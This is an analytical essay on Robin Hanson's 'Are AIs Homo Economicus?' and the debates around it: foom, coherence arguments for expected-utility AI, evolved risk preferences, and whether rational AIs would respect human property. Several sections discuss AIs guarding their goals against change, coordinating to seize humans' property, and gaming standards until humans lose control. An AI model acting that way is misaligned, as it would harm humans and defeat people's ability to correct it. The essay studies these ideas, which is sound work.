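# Robin Hanson's "Are AIs Homo Economicus?" and rational-agent models of future AI

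## What Hanson argued, and what Yudkowsky answered

Robin Hanson's *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* is a short post published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 9 December 2008. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that economists' simple models of people describe artificial intelligences about as well as they describe people, because the models leave out nearly everything specifically human. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog and worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two had been arguing in public since mid-November. The institute later collected their posts and some of the comments in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

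By Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be thinking about how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over its likely first form. Yudkowsky expected AI that programmers write directly, while Hanson thought ems, which are computer emulations of particular human brains, would probably come first.

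Hanson and Yudkowsky's main disagreement was over "foom", a very fast rise in AI capability through self-improvement. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men's predictions, opens with Yudkowsky's definition of foom as a fast, local jump that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades and ends with an AI far smarter than anything else around. Local means inside one AI or one project. In a non-local foom, a whole economy of AIs speeds up together, each gaining from improvements that others make. Hanson found the non-local kind believable and guessed that the world economy might come to double every week to month. He gave less than a 1% chance to a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he read Yudkowsky as giving it more than 10%.

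### The complaint about black boxes

On 8 December, in a post called "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky tried to identify what bothered him most about Hanson's analysis, and settled on its agents. As he read it, Hanson's future was full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only more numerous and cheaper to build, teach and run. Nobody in the model opens a box to enlarge the brain inside, rewrite its software or even run it faster.

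Yudkowsky thought there was a great deal to gain by opening it. Human neurons run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors, and evolution put the human brain together haphazardly on top of a chimpanzee's, so he saw no reason to think either the hardware or the software was near its limit. He also didn't accept that more agents can substitute for better ones. Ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred researchers do in a hundred years. A chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. If he is right, an economist who models AI as a larger and cheaper workforce is modeling the least important change it could bring.

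Yudkowsky also offered a small model of how speed alone might affect growth. In it, researchers raise computing power exponentially with the time they have spent working, τ, so that power equals e^τ. For human researchers, τ is just calendar time t, which gives Moore's law. If the researchers instead run on the computers they are designing, their working time passes as fast as the machines run. Then dτ/dt = e^τ, and the solution is τ = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Computing power is then 1/(C − t), which goes to infinity at the finite date C. (Yudkowsky appears to use y for both computing power and working time, which makes the original harder to follow.) Changing only the researchers' clock speed thus turns exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. He did not claim that growth would really become infinite, only that the curve would hold for as long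 as Moore's law would otherwise have stayed exponential.

Hanson had already objected to this style of reasoning the day before, in "Wrapping Up". Anyone who picks two quantities that speed each other up, and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can get acceleration to infinity. In real economies dozens of factors interact, and total growth is usually just exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. So Yudkowsky's model was a drastic simplification too. In the comments under "True Sources of Disagreement", Hanson protested that he had talked about communities of faster ems, and that any model of minds usable for forecasting has to leave out detail. He added that most people complain that economists ignore too much about human beings, and asked what excess human detail Yudkowsky thought they retained.

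### The argument of the post

*Are AIs Homo Economicus?* is that comment at greater length. Hanson begins by conceding the usual criticism that economists neglect almost everything and make false assumptions. He says they do this because they could not otherwise solve their models, and that physicists do the same. Unless they have a reason not to, physicists treat masses as points, structures as rigid, densities as uniform and surfaces as frictionless.

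Ignoring friction gives roughly the right speed for an ice block sliding down a smooth ramp, but it also implies that a braking car never stops. The assumption is false in both cases, so being false can't be the reason to reject it. For Hanson, the question in each context is which omissions and false assumptions would mislead the most.

Yudkowsky did not object to simplification itself, but he and Hanson had already disagreed about how to tell a harmless omission from a bad one. In November Hanson had used a hammer as an example. Calculating the energy of its blow requires its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil. Judging it as wall decoration requires its texture and colour, and estimating how hard it is to carry in a toolkit requires its volume and mass. Yudkowsky replied that volume and mass are not enough, because a thin ten-foot pin has little of either but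 is still awkward to pack. People notice this by picturing someone trying to pack it, so he concluded that choosing the right details requires a picture of the mechanism. Hanson put more weight on track record, since thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the abstractions of growth economics on other systems.

Hanson says that economists assume by default that people are identical, immortal and risk-neutral (they care only about the average payoff of a gamble), that their desires are selfish, material and stable, that they know everything and make no mental mistakes, and that they perfectly enforce every deal. This idealised agent is usually called *homo economicus*, which gives the post its title. Economists drop these assumptions one at a time when they have reason to, and they have models of people who die, dislike risk, are altruistic or spiteful, make mistakes, or make deals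 that might go unenforced. But the default agent is barely human, and some of the assumptions, such as immortality and identical agents, suit software better than people. Hanson therefore concludes that, to a first approximation, economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans.

Hanson is defending a method of modelling, not claiming that AIs will be perfectly rational. Economists who use the default agent don't believe that people are perfectly rational either. Hanson also didn't take it for granted that AIs would be selfish. Two days earlier, he had asked Yudkowsky why anyone should assume this of AIs whose designers had not explicitly made them friendly. The post does not rely on Steve Omohundro's prediction, made the same year, that self-improving AIs would tend to become rational agents, or on Hanson's own predictions in "Evolved Desires" about what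 competition would lead future creatures, including AIs, to want.

### Where the inference is weak

Hanson's argument answers the charge that economic agents are too human, but it doesn't follow that the models are as safe to use on AIs as on people. A rule that predicts how far a ball flies from how hard it is thrown can leave out gravity if every throw is on Earth, but the same rule will fail on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. Likewise, a model may contain nothing about human nature and still work well only because it has only been applied to humans. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in the comments on 8 December, where he expected economists to have norms that worked for describing humans, "full stop".

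In a comment on Hanson's post, a reader named Cameron asked whether present economic systems would stay even remotely secure if all humans suddenly lost any intrinsic desire for status. Cameron suspected they would not, because status games distract people and keep their competition in a fairly safe arena. Hanson answered that economists might know something about how behaviour would change without such desires, and asked how Cameron knew that ems or AIs would lack them. This is a good reply about ems, who would inherit human desires along with the human brain, but it leaves the matter open for AIs.

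Economists who have since taken up the question are warier than Hanson was. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) start from much the same place, noting that developers build AI systems to pursue objectives given the available actions and information, which is how economists already describe an agent. But they reject the idea that "simple relabeling" of existing models will do, partly because small differences between human and artificial agents can grow large once many agents interact. For example, in a big market where AIs shop on people's behalf, the AIs' mental mistakes do little harm to prices if they are independent and average out to zero. If the AIs all err in the same direction, prices stop reflecting what people want. A million copies of one AI would tend to err in the same direction, so assuming that nobody makes mental mistakes, which is often harmless when economists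 model a million different humans, becomes a serious omission.

Another critique, the essay *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* on the forum LessWrong, attacks assumptions so basic that economists seldom state them. Market models need distinct players that can be counted, and it is unclear how to count AIs that can be copied, forked and merged. The models also need fairly stable preferences, enforced property rights, and a clear line between labour and capital. More generally, the essay argues that the hard part of economics is choosing what to keep from a complicated reality, and that the mathematics afterwards is comparatively easy. Hanson could accept that claim. The disagreement is over whether the modelling choices economists made for human economies will also work for economies of AIs.

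### What Hanson would add for AIs

Hanson thought the default agent could be improved, and his post lists features that would make economic models fit AIs better. AIs would share some of these features with ems: a mind could be copied, restored from a backup, and run faster or slower as needed. AIs might also trade parts of minds, or reveal the insides of their minds to show that they are committed to an action or honestly hold a stated belief. But Hanson warned that a mind that expects inspection may move its self-deception into the process that produces its beliefs, so that it sincerely holds a convenient falsehood. To counter this, he suggested an audit trail showing where each belief came from.

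Some of these additions would change what the models predict. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hadfield and Koh cite 2004 work by Moshe Tennenholtz in which the players submit programs that can read each other's source code. A program can then cooperate if its opponent's code matches its own and betray otherwise. If two selfish players both submit this program, they cooperate, contrary to the textbook prediction, and neither gains by switching to another program.

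Hanson ended the post puzzled by Yudkowsky's claim that if people were "really genuinely selfish" the economy would fall apart, or would at least need vastly more policing. He replied that economists think they understand well enough how selfish creatures cooperate. They might spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more, and a global economy could survive. Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky's belief about selfishness was why he feared even a non-local foom.

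### The exchange in the comments

In a brief reply, Yudkowsky agreed that, aside from one omission, "AIs are more like economic agents than humans are". Hanson had left out, as Yudkowsky had complained the day before, that AIs can expand their brains onto more hardware and redesign their own software. Yudkowsky thought the returns to doing so rise much more steeply than the returns to running faster, let alone to being more numerous. He also corrected Hanson on selfishness, saying his remark had been about selfish humans, whose limited attention makes it hard to watch everyone who might cheat them. An AI that can monitor all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code does not have this problem, and he feared that AIs would coordinate too well and cut humans out of their legal systems.

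Hanson replied to the charge of omission by saying that economists assume every kind of product can improve in cost and performance, and that they have many detailed models of how this happens. His picture already included bigger hardware and better software, as mind parts that AIs could buy or sell. He said that "exactly the debate we've been having" was about how easy such parts are to improve and how much a mind's productivity gains from better ones.

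This meets part of the objection. If Yudkowsky meant that economics cannot account for minds that improve, Hanson showed that he was wrong. But Yudkowsky's comment was about how steep the curves are, and Hanson's reply gives no number for that. Both men gave numbers elsewhere in the debate, and they were far apart. Hanson had imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, for a gain of about a millionfold, or six orders of magnitude. He called that nowhere near enough for one AI to take over the world, and on 10 December he put the growth required at over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that it would take some years to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach molecular nanotechnology, with more growth to follow. Hanson's millionfold gain would therefore have covered all the growth in Yudkowsky's estimate between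 the critical point and nanotechnology.

Hanson's reply also assumes that parts of minds can be traded. Yudkowsky had argued earlier in the debate that an AI would find it far easier to modify its own code than to sell the modification to an AI with different code, so improvements would stay where they were made. Hanson's view has held up better on this point. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts, AI developers converged on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer. Engineers now routinely reuse what one network has learned in another, and can even make a working image generator by averaging the internal numbers of two related ones. However, human engineers did the sharing in these cases. Shared improvements also count much more against a local foom than against a non-local one, and they don't show how steep the returns are.

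Neither man raised a further difficulty in the exchange, which is that an AI buying a new part for its own mind is both customer and product. In an ordinary model of product improvement, the customer's tastes stay fixed while the product changes, and those tastes determine what counts as better. Hadfield and Koh describe an agent that deliberately adopts different preferences for the next period because its altered future self will better serve its present preferences, and they list such cases among the open problems. Economists could still treat self-redesign as shopping if they assumed that an AI's desires survive the redesign unchanged. Hanson included stable desires in his list of default assumptions, which he offered as a convenience.

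## Whether advanced AIs would become expected-utility maximisers

A year before Hanson's post, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that we should expect AIs to have stable desires, not just assume so for convenience. In a September 2007 talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, he predicted that economists' model of a rational agent would describe AIs much better than it describes people. Yudkowsky later conceded something close to this to Hanson. Omohundro thought that any AI able to rewrite itself would become an expected-utility maximiser. Hanson's argument relied instead on competition, which he expected to shape what AIs want, whatever they wanted at the start.

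### Expected utility and its axioms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To get the expected utility of an action a, multiply the utility of each possible outcome o by its probability and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

If a win is worth 10 to a chess player, a draw 4 and a loss 0, then an even chance of winning or losing has an expected utility of 5, so the player should choose it over a sure draw.

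In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula, for some utility function, exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery ticket with X as the prize to the same ticket with Y as the prize.
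- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mix of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mix. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it.

The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences relate to one another, but not what those preferences are about. Utility can depend on the agent's own wealth, other people's happiness or the number of chess games it wins. It can also rise more slowly as wealth grows, which makes the agent reluctant to gamble with money. So an expected-utility maximiser need not be *homo economicus*, who is also selfish and, by default, risk-neutral.

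### Self-modification

Omohundro made his argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and again in a March 2008 talk on "The Basic AI Drives", published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It starts with an AI that has some goal, can predict the effects of its actions, and can change its own software. A better algorithm will help with every later task, but a change that slightly alters the goal will do equally lasting damage by the AI's present standards. The AI therefore has reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything. If it wants to play both chess and checkers, it also has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and a utility function specifies that trade-off.

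Earlier theorists started from axioms they thought a rational agent should accept. Omohundro doubted that an AI with a complicated history would necessarily obey anyone's axioms, so he tried to show that breaking them puts an agent at a disadvantage. He used "vulnerability" to mean anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

His simplest example is a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. She starts in Palo Alto with 10 units of money and will pay 1 unit for each move to a city she likes better. She pays 1 to reach San Francisco, 1 to reach Berkeley and 1 to return to Palo Alto. She is then back where she began, with only 7 units left, and is willing to set off again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

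Beliefs can have the same defect. An agent that gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 60% chance will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 on heads and 0.60 for one worth 1 on tails. It then spends 1.20 and gets back exactly 1. Omohundro concluded that an agent without any vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

Competitors and natural selection also punish such mistakes, but only the ones that come up. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered bumpers. A self-improving AI can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and it has an incentive to remove them all if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

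Such an AI would also protect its utility function, since a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. This is a reason to expect an AI's desires to survive a redesign. The economic account, which treats self-improvement as shopping, depends on that assumption. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, one of which he credited to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. An AI might gain by adding a taste for revenge to its utility function and showing the result to a rival, because this would make credible its threat to retaliate even when retaliating would harm it.

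### What the money pump leaves out

An agent can be exploitable and still not want to change. If the traveller fixed her preferences by ceasing to prefer Palo Alto to Berkeley, she would then rank Berkeley first and pay to go there from Palo Alto. By her present preferences, she would be paying to end up somewhere worse. An agent that has never had a utility function might also worry that writing one down would permanently leave out something it valued. The losses from being exploitable may also be small. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they seldom pay the same person repeatedly for nothing. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director has a consistent ranking, and companies survive.

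Omohundro had partly allowed for this by making the incentive depend on how much effort the repair takes. Software is also much easier to edit than a brain, so people's tolerance of their own inconsistencies is weak evidence about AIs. But if the incentive depends on the effort involved, the argument supports only the prediction that AIs will become more consistent where inconsistency does them serious harm, and they could stop well short of full expected-utility maximisation.

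Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any behaviour, one can define a utility function over whole histories that scores 1 whenever the agent does what it would in fact do in that situation, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this function perfectly. Shah's example of a robot that constantly twitches therefore counts as an expected-utility maximiser, yet the robot has no goal in the ordinary sense, and it is unclear what exploiting it would mean. The traveller need not be irrational either, if she values the round trip itself.

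An economist who knows only that an AI maximises the expected value of some utility function cannot predict what it will do. Omohundro could make specific predictions because he assumed an AI that already had a goal in the world. Shah agreed that nobody would build a superintelligence that only twitches, but pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build AIs and does not follow from the theorem.

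Katja Grace replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) that there is a pressure towards having goals, which is a weaker claim than that every intelligent agent provably has them. The pressure is easiest to see in an AI that already has some goals but also has habits that interfere with them, because it will achieve its goals better if it drops those habits.

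Training is a more direct source of goals. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning on long tasks, rewarding them for the final result. A model that undoes its own work scores worse, so training favours behaviour that steers towards results, and a utility function over results does rule out some behaviour. But such training need not produce an AI that cares only about results. A model could learn both to finish its tasks and to keep certain rules for their own sake, and which takes priority depends on the training.

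The most mathematical objection is that Omohundro's theorem does not exist. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result does not address exploitation, and that the other theorems people cite either concern only beliefs or assume completeness, meaning that the agent ranks all its options. Omohundro had overlooked this assumption, and so treated an agent without circular preferences as if its ranking were complete.

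Thornley illustrates an incomplete ranking with an agent that prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor its lost wedding album to the other. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If adding the dollar makes no difference, the agent has what he calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

A gap in an agent's preferences could expose it to a money pump, but a simple rule can prevent this. An agent holding the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. Its preferences don't require the second swap, so it can follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences,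 as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming. If every option on a path were worse than something it had to give up, it would not have taken that path. The rule does not help the circular traveller in this way, because it could stop her losses only by making her refuse a trip she wants.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems exist, that they are clearly about a kind of coherence, and that completeness seems reasonable. The title does overstate the case. But even if completeness is reasonable, that isn't evidence that an AI without it would lose anything, and such losses were supposed to drive the AI to change. Gaps in an AI's preferences would also matter to an economist, because an agent with gaps has no exact rate at which it will trade one thing for another, and what it accepts can depend on what it turned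 down earlier.

### Whether economics is evidence

In 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the evidence for expected utility as a theory of intelligent agents in general. Ngo asked whether the predictive successes of economics count. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had shaped humans to run around the savanna and they also went to the Moon. In his view, anyone who connects utility mainly with economics is thinking of it far too narrowly.

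Ngo wanted predictions that somebody had made before seeing the results. Yudkowsky replied that utility theory seldom provides these, because most of its predictions were already common sense. For example, if a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they will look for another. He did predict that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to put weights on outcomes and on how likely they are, and roughly multiply the two when it divides limited resources between plans. Ngo still found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for AIs nobody had built made so few new predictions about things people could already check.

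Ngo's question about economics has a fairly clear answer, though neither he nor Hanson gave it. Economists' models often work for people, even though people break the axioms in ways that behavioural economists have documented at length. The models' success therefore can't depend on each person obeying the axioms, so it is poor evidence that AIs will obey them. It does support Hanson's defence of economics, which was that false assumptions are often harmless.

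In *3rd discussion*, his summary of the conversation, Ngo also compared it with the foom debate. He thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction in each case, and that deep learning had since made recursive self-improvement less relevant than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed only that self-improvement could take AI far beyond human level, not that it was how AI would reach that level. Omohundro's argument is limited in the same way, because it applies only once an AI can examine and redesign itself.

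### Competition

Competition can produce consistent agents even if no agent wants to be consistent, because inconsistent agents lose their resources or die out. Hanson thought competition would also determine what the survivors want. In *Evolved Desires*, posted on 5 December 2008, he argued that unless a single power comes to control everything, future creatures will have whatever desires best perpetuate their lineages (a lineage is a creature together with its descendants or copies).

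The attitude to risk that selection favours depends on whether members of a lineage share the risk. If each copy of an AI takes an independent gamble, the wins and losses average out, and the lineage does best by taking every gamble with a good average return. But if all the copies win or lose together, one bad result can wipe them out. Hanson used this distinction in *Evolved Preferences* (1997) to explain why people worry less about car accidents than about war or plague. For shared risks, he argued, selection favours logarithmic preferences, which value each doubling of resources equally.

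Shulman disagreed. He expected the winning lineages to value twice the final share of the accessible universe twice as much. Such a lineage would be indifferent between a guaranteed 1% in a peaceful split with 99 others and a 1% chance of taking everything, because its expected share is 1% either way.

A lineage with logarithmic preferences would refuse to trade a sure 1% share for a 1% chance of everything. The sure share has a utility of ln(0.01), or about −4.6. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.01 × ln(1) + 0.99 × ln(0), which is minus infinity. Even if the losers kept a millionth of everything, the gamble's expected utility would be only about −13.7, and the lineage would need a two-thirds chance of winning to accept. If losing means extinction, it would accept only if it were certain to win. Strictly, that breaks the continuity axiom, so Hanson's creature is not quite a von Neumann-Morgenstern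 agent where extinction is possible.

Hanson supported his view with a formula:

U(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(r_N)

A lineage's resources grow by a factor r in each of N periods. The function U gives the value the lineage places on its final total, and it implies a function u for how the lineage values growth in a single period. Hanson claimed that for a wide range of U, u is approximately logarithmic in r when N is large.

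But the claim fails for Shulman's linear case. If U(x) = x and the periods are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values:

E[r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N] = E[r₁] × E[r₂] × … × E[r_N]

The lineage makes this as large as possible by maximising average growth in each period, so it stays risk-neutral however many periods there are. Hanson's formula is exact only if U is logarithmic to begin with.

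Wei Dai illustrated the objection with a numerical example in the comments on *Evolved Desires*. In each of 3,000 periods, a cautious creature leaves 100 offspring. A risky one leaves either 1 or 1,000 with equal chance, and all the risky creatures get the same result. The risky choice averages 500.5 offspring per period, so it gives a far larger expected final population. In a typical history, though, half the periods go badly, leaving the risky lineage with 10^4,500 members and the cautious one with 10^6,000. The risky lineage ends up larger only if more than 2,000 of the 3,000 periods go well, and the chance of that is below one in 10^73.

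Dai also described a 2003 result by the economist Hans-Werner Sinn, in which a preference wins if the creatures that have it almost surely come to outnumber the rest. Logarithmic preferences win by that test, which is a sensible one for predicting which creatures will be around. So Hanson's conclusion holds for a long series of shared risks, even though his formula doesn't establish it. The economist Paul Samuelson had made the corresponding point about investment, that the strategy that almost surely earns the most can still be wrong for an investor who cares about the average return, because the rare exceptions are so large.

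Shulman replied that the case for logarithmic preferences assumes endless repetition, while the accessible universe is finite. A limit on growth also changes Dai's example. If no population can exceed 10^6,000, the enormous wins that made the risky choice attractive disappear, and a lineage with linear preferences also chooses the safe option. That lineage would still be indifferent about taking Shulman's gamble if it were the last one. Shulman and Dai therefore disagree most about a final, decisive gamble.

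Hanson answered that a battle for the solar system would be one of many occasions on which a lineage might die out, and that evolution could not have prepared creatures to treat the last occasion differently, because no earlier occasion had been the last. This is persuasive for creatures that inherit their attitudes from a long line of survivors, but an AI that reasons directly from a goal about the distant future could work out that no more gambles are coming. Also, in Hanson's model each lineage bets only its own resources, whereas Shulman's gambler bets everyone's. If 100 lineages each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%, however cautious everyone else was.

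The assumptions an economist should make about an AI therefore depend on where its preferences came from. Self-modification would at most produce an agent that pursues its goals consistently and protects them from change, and those goals could be altruistic. Long competition would produce an agent that is devoted to its own lineage but avoids shared risks. Neither process leads to the selfish, risk-neutral agent that is the default in Hanson's post.

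## Whether rational AIs would trade with humans and respect their property

Hanson thought that if AIs turned out rational and selfish, like the default agent in economists' models, humans could live safely among them. Yudkowsky thought such AIs would agree with each other to cut humans out. The remark about "genuinely selfish" people that puzzled Hanson comes from an argument about this in the comments on his post "Wrapping Up", which their book of the debate includes.

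Hanson had written that people cooperate on the largest scales because they dislike risk, their values conflict mainly over resources, which fighting destroys, and they have institutions that enforce mutually beneficial deals. Yudkowsky answered that this leaves out honour. People evolved to feel bound by their agreements, and he thought these feelings still hold a global economy together. He gave the example of failed states, where police stop buses to collect bribes from passengers. Police with no restraint would shoot the passengers and loot the bodies, unless they expected to collect more bribes from them later.

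Yudkowsky also discussed AIs in the same comment, in a part that Hanson's later post does not quote. He wrote that if AIs have no innate concern for humans, cutting slow, defenceless and unproductive humans out of the system would be a "trivial coordination problem". He later clarified that he had meant selfish humans, not selfish AIs, which makes the two parts of the comment consistent. Because he expected AIs to coordinate easily, a non-local foom did not reassure him. AIs might keep one another in check and still have no reason to stop anyone from robbing humans.

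Hanson replied that evolved feelings help mainly with local cooperation, while large-scale cooperation depends on institutions, which AIs would need too. He thought it would be hard to exterminate humans without damaging the institutions that kept peace among the AIs.

Hanson's "Two Visions Of Heritage", posted the same day as the piece on *homo economicus*, describes what humans could expect to keep. No system lets a few companies own every word and charge for each use, partly because nobody would enforce it. Likewise, Hanson did not expect future creatures to enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients", people who survive from earlier eras. But he thought they probably would enforce limited rights, to land or sunlight for example, to keep the peace among themselves. Even unproductive ancients would then receive a tiny fraction of an enormous income, which would be plenty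 to live on.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would reject a legal system that favoured the ancients. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. The question is awkward for him because his argument depends on AIs acting together to cancel large claims but leaving small ones alone. Small claims are less worth taking, which helps his case. But humans own most of the land on Earth, and AIs that want it may not regard that as a small claim.

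### A game of respect and seizure

A repeated game makes the disagreement more precise. In each period, an AI chooses whether to respect a human's property. Respecting it pays the AI 3 per period. Seizing it pays 5 once, and then 1 per period because the two are in conflict. The AI multiplies a payoff one period away by a discount factor δ, a payoff two periods away by δ², and so on. A patient AI has a δ close to 1. The two policies are worth:

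Respect: 3 / (1 − δ)

Seize: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Respect is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more. At exactly 1/2, both policies are worth 6.

Now suppose the human can't retaliate, and the AI earns 4 per period after the seizure. It gets 5 instead of 3 at first, and 4 instead of 3 in every later period. No discount factor makes respect worthwhile, because the AI gets more from seizure in every period.

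Other AIs can restore the original result if they see the seizure as a threat to themselves and punish it. If punishment is certain and again leaves the seizer with only 1 per period, respecting property is rational whenever δ is at least 1/2. If punishment comes with probability p, the seizer's average later payoff is 4 − 3p, and respecting property is rational when δ ≥ 2 / (1 + 3p). With a two-thirds chance of punishment, δ must be at least 2/3. With a chance of one-third or less, even the most patient AI seizes property, unless it dislikes risk.

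Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether other AIs would punish an AI that robs humans. Hanson argues that they would have reason to stop it, because the robbery damages the institutions that protect every AI. Yudkowsky argues that AIs could instead agree on a rule that permits taking from humans but never from AIs, and inspect each other's code to verify that all of them will follow it. Robbing a human would then threaten no AI, so none would have enough reason to punish it.

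The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a historical example of selective seizure in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of its victims, many of whom were merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent to an arrested merchant could not recover the money, so they became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants in general. Hanson would expect such damage to spread. But the damage did not stop the Inquisition, and it spread because the victims were active traders who owed money to others. Humans who had retired from the economy would have fewer such ties.

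### What comparative advantage proves

People often argue that AIs would prefer trade to seizure because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of research or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a human can produce 1 unit or make 1 repair. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each repair it makes, while the human gives up only 1. If the AI gives the human 5 units of research for a repair, both are better off.

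Under the principle of comparative advantage, owners with different relative costs can gain from exchange, but a human's gains may be too small to live on. If an AI can make a repair in six minutes that takes a human an hour, it will never pay more for the human's hour than six minutes of its own time is worth. If anyone can run another such AI for a cent an hour, the human's hourly wage can't exceed a tenth of a cent.

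Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. They argue that as AIs get better at the tasks they value most, they give up more by spending an hour on anything else, so they have more reason to hire humans for other work. This argument holds as long as computing power stays scarce. If AIs can cheaply build more computers, an hour of an AI's time becomes less valuable, and the highest wage it would pay a human falls. They accept that an AI that was better than humans at every task and had no limit on its own labour would not need to trade with them.

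Comparative advantage also can't show that trade beats seizure, because it assumes that each side keeps what it owns. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins by stating that theft is profitable when the value of the property, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of what the human might produce with it. Better AIs can do more with the same land and energy, while the human's output stays the same, so progress in AI can raise the gains from both trade and theft.

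### Law or shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson described a workshop where most of the two dozen experts agreed that it was very important for future robots to have the right values. He thought they had missed the main issue. He argued that people who have to choose a new country look for somewhere they can prosper without fear of theft or violence, and don't consult surveys of its inhabitants' values. As long as robots were not vastly more capable than humans, Hanson wanted them to be as capable and law-abiding as possible, because they would make good trading partners.

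Once robots are far ahead, humans would resemble retirees choosing where to live. They would have savings but few skills to offer, and would mainly need neighbours who respected property. Hanson expected humans to have a long and prosperous retirement if the robots used the same law with them as among themselves. Yudkowsky had rejected that condition the year before.

Human retirees have protections that this comparison leaves out. Young workers who might vote to confiscate pensions expect to grow old themselves, and they care about their parents. AIs might have a motive like the first. An AI that leads the economy today will be slow compared with later models, so it has reason to fear a rule that lets the productive take from the unproductive. But AIs could avoid this danger by making a rule that applies only to humans, or by upgrading themselves so they never fall behind.

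AIs may also have less use for law in general. The abstract of a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, traces the value of law to human limitations. People can't process much information, favour their friends, and find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. This fits Yudkowsky's picture, though AIs with conflicting goals would still need some way to settle disputes.

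*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a direct reply to Hanson, argues that trading with the world economy is good, but that shared values would be far better because the economy's main aim would then be to please us. Hanson's case is partly about feasibility. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was AIs with provably benign values that would pass to every system they created. Hanson thought it easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. But if AIs enforce those contracts, humans still depend on what the AIs want.

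### AIs as agents, and as principals

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson applied economics to a different fear about AI, a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's scenario, people hand over more and more decisions to AIs that pursue easily measured targets, such as profits or a low number of complaints about the police. The targets gradually diverge from what people want. Some AIs also come to seek influence and to game whatever standard people apply to them. Eventually so many automated systems fail together that humans can't regain control.

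Hanson treated this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) that has its own interests and information. Agents can use information the principal lacks to earn more than the minimum they would accept for the job, and economists call the extra an agency rent. Hanson expected these rents, and the principal's losses, to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. He knew of nothing in the principal-agent literature to suggest that smarter agents make their principals worse off, let alone cause an apocalypse. Most models in that literature already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are usually modest. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom, and wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by hiring someone smarter.

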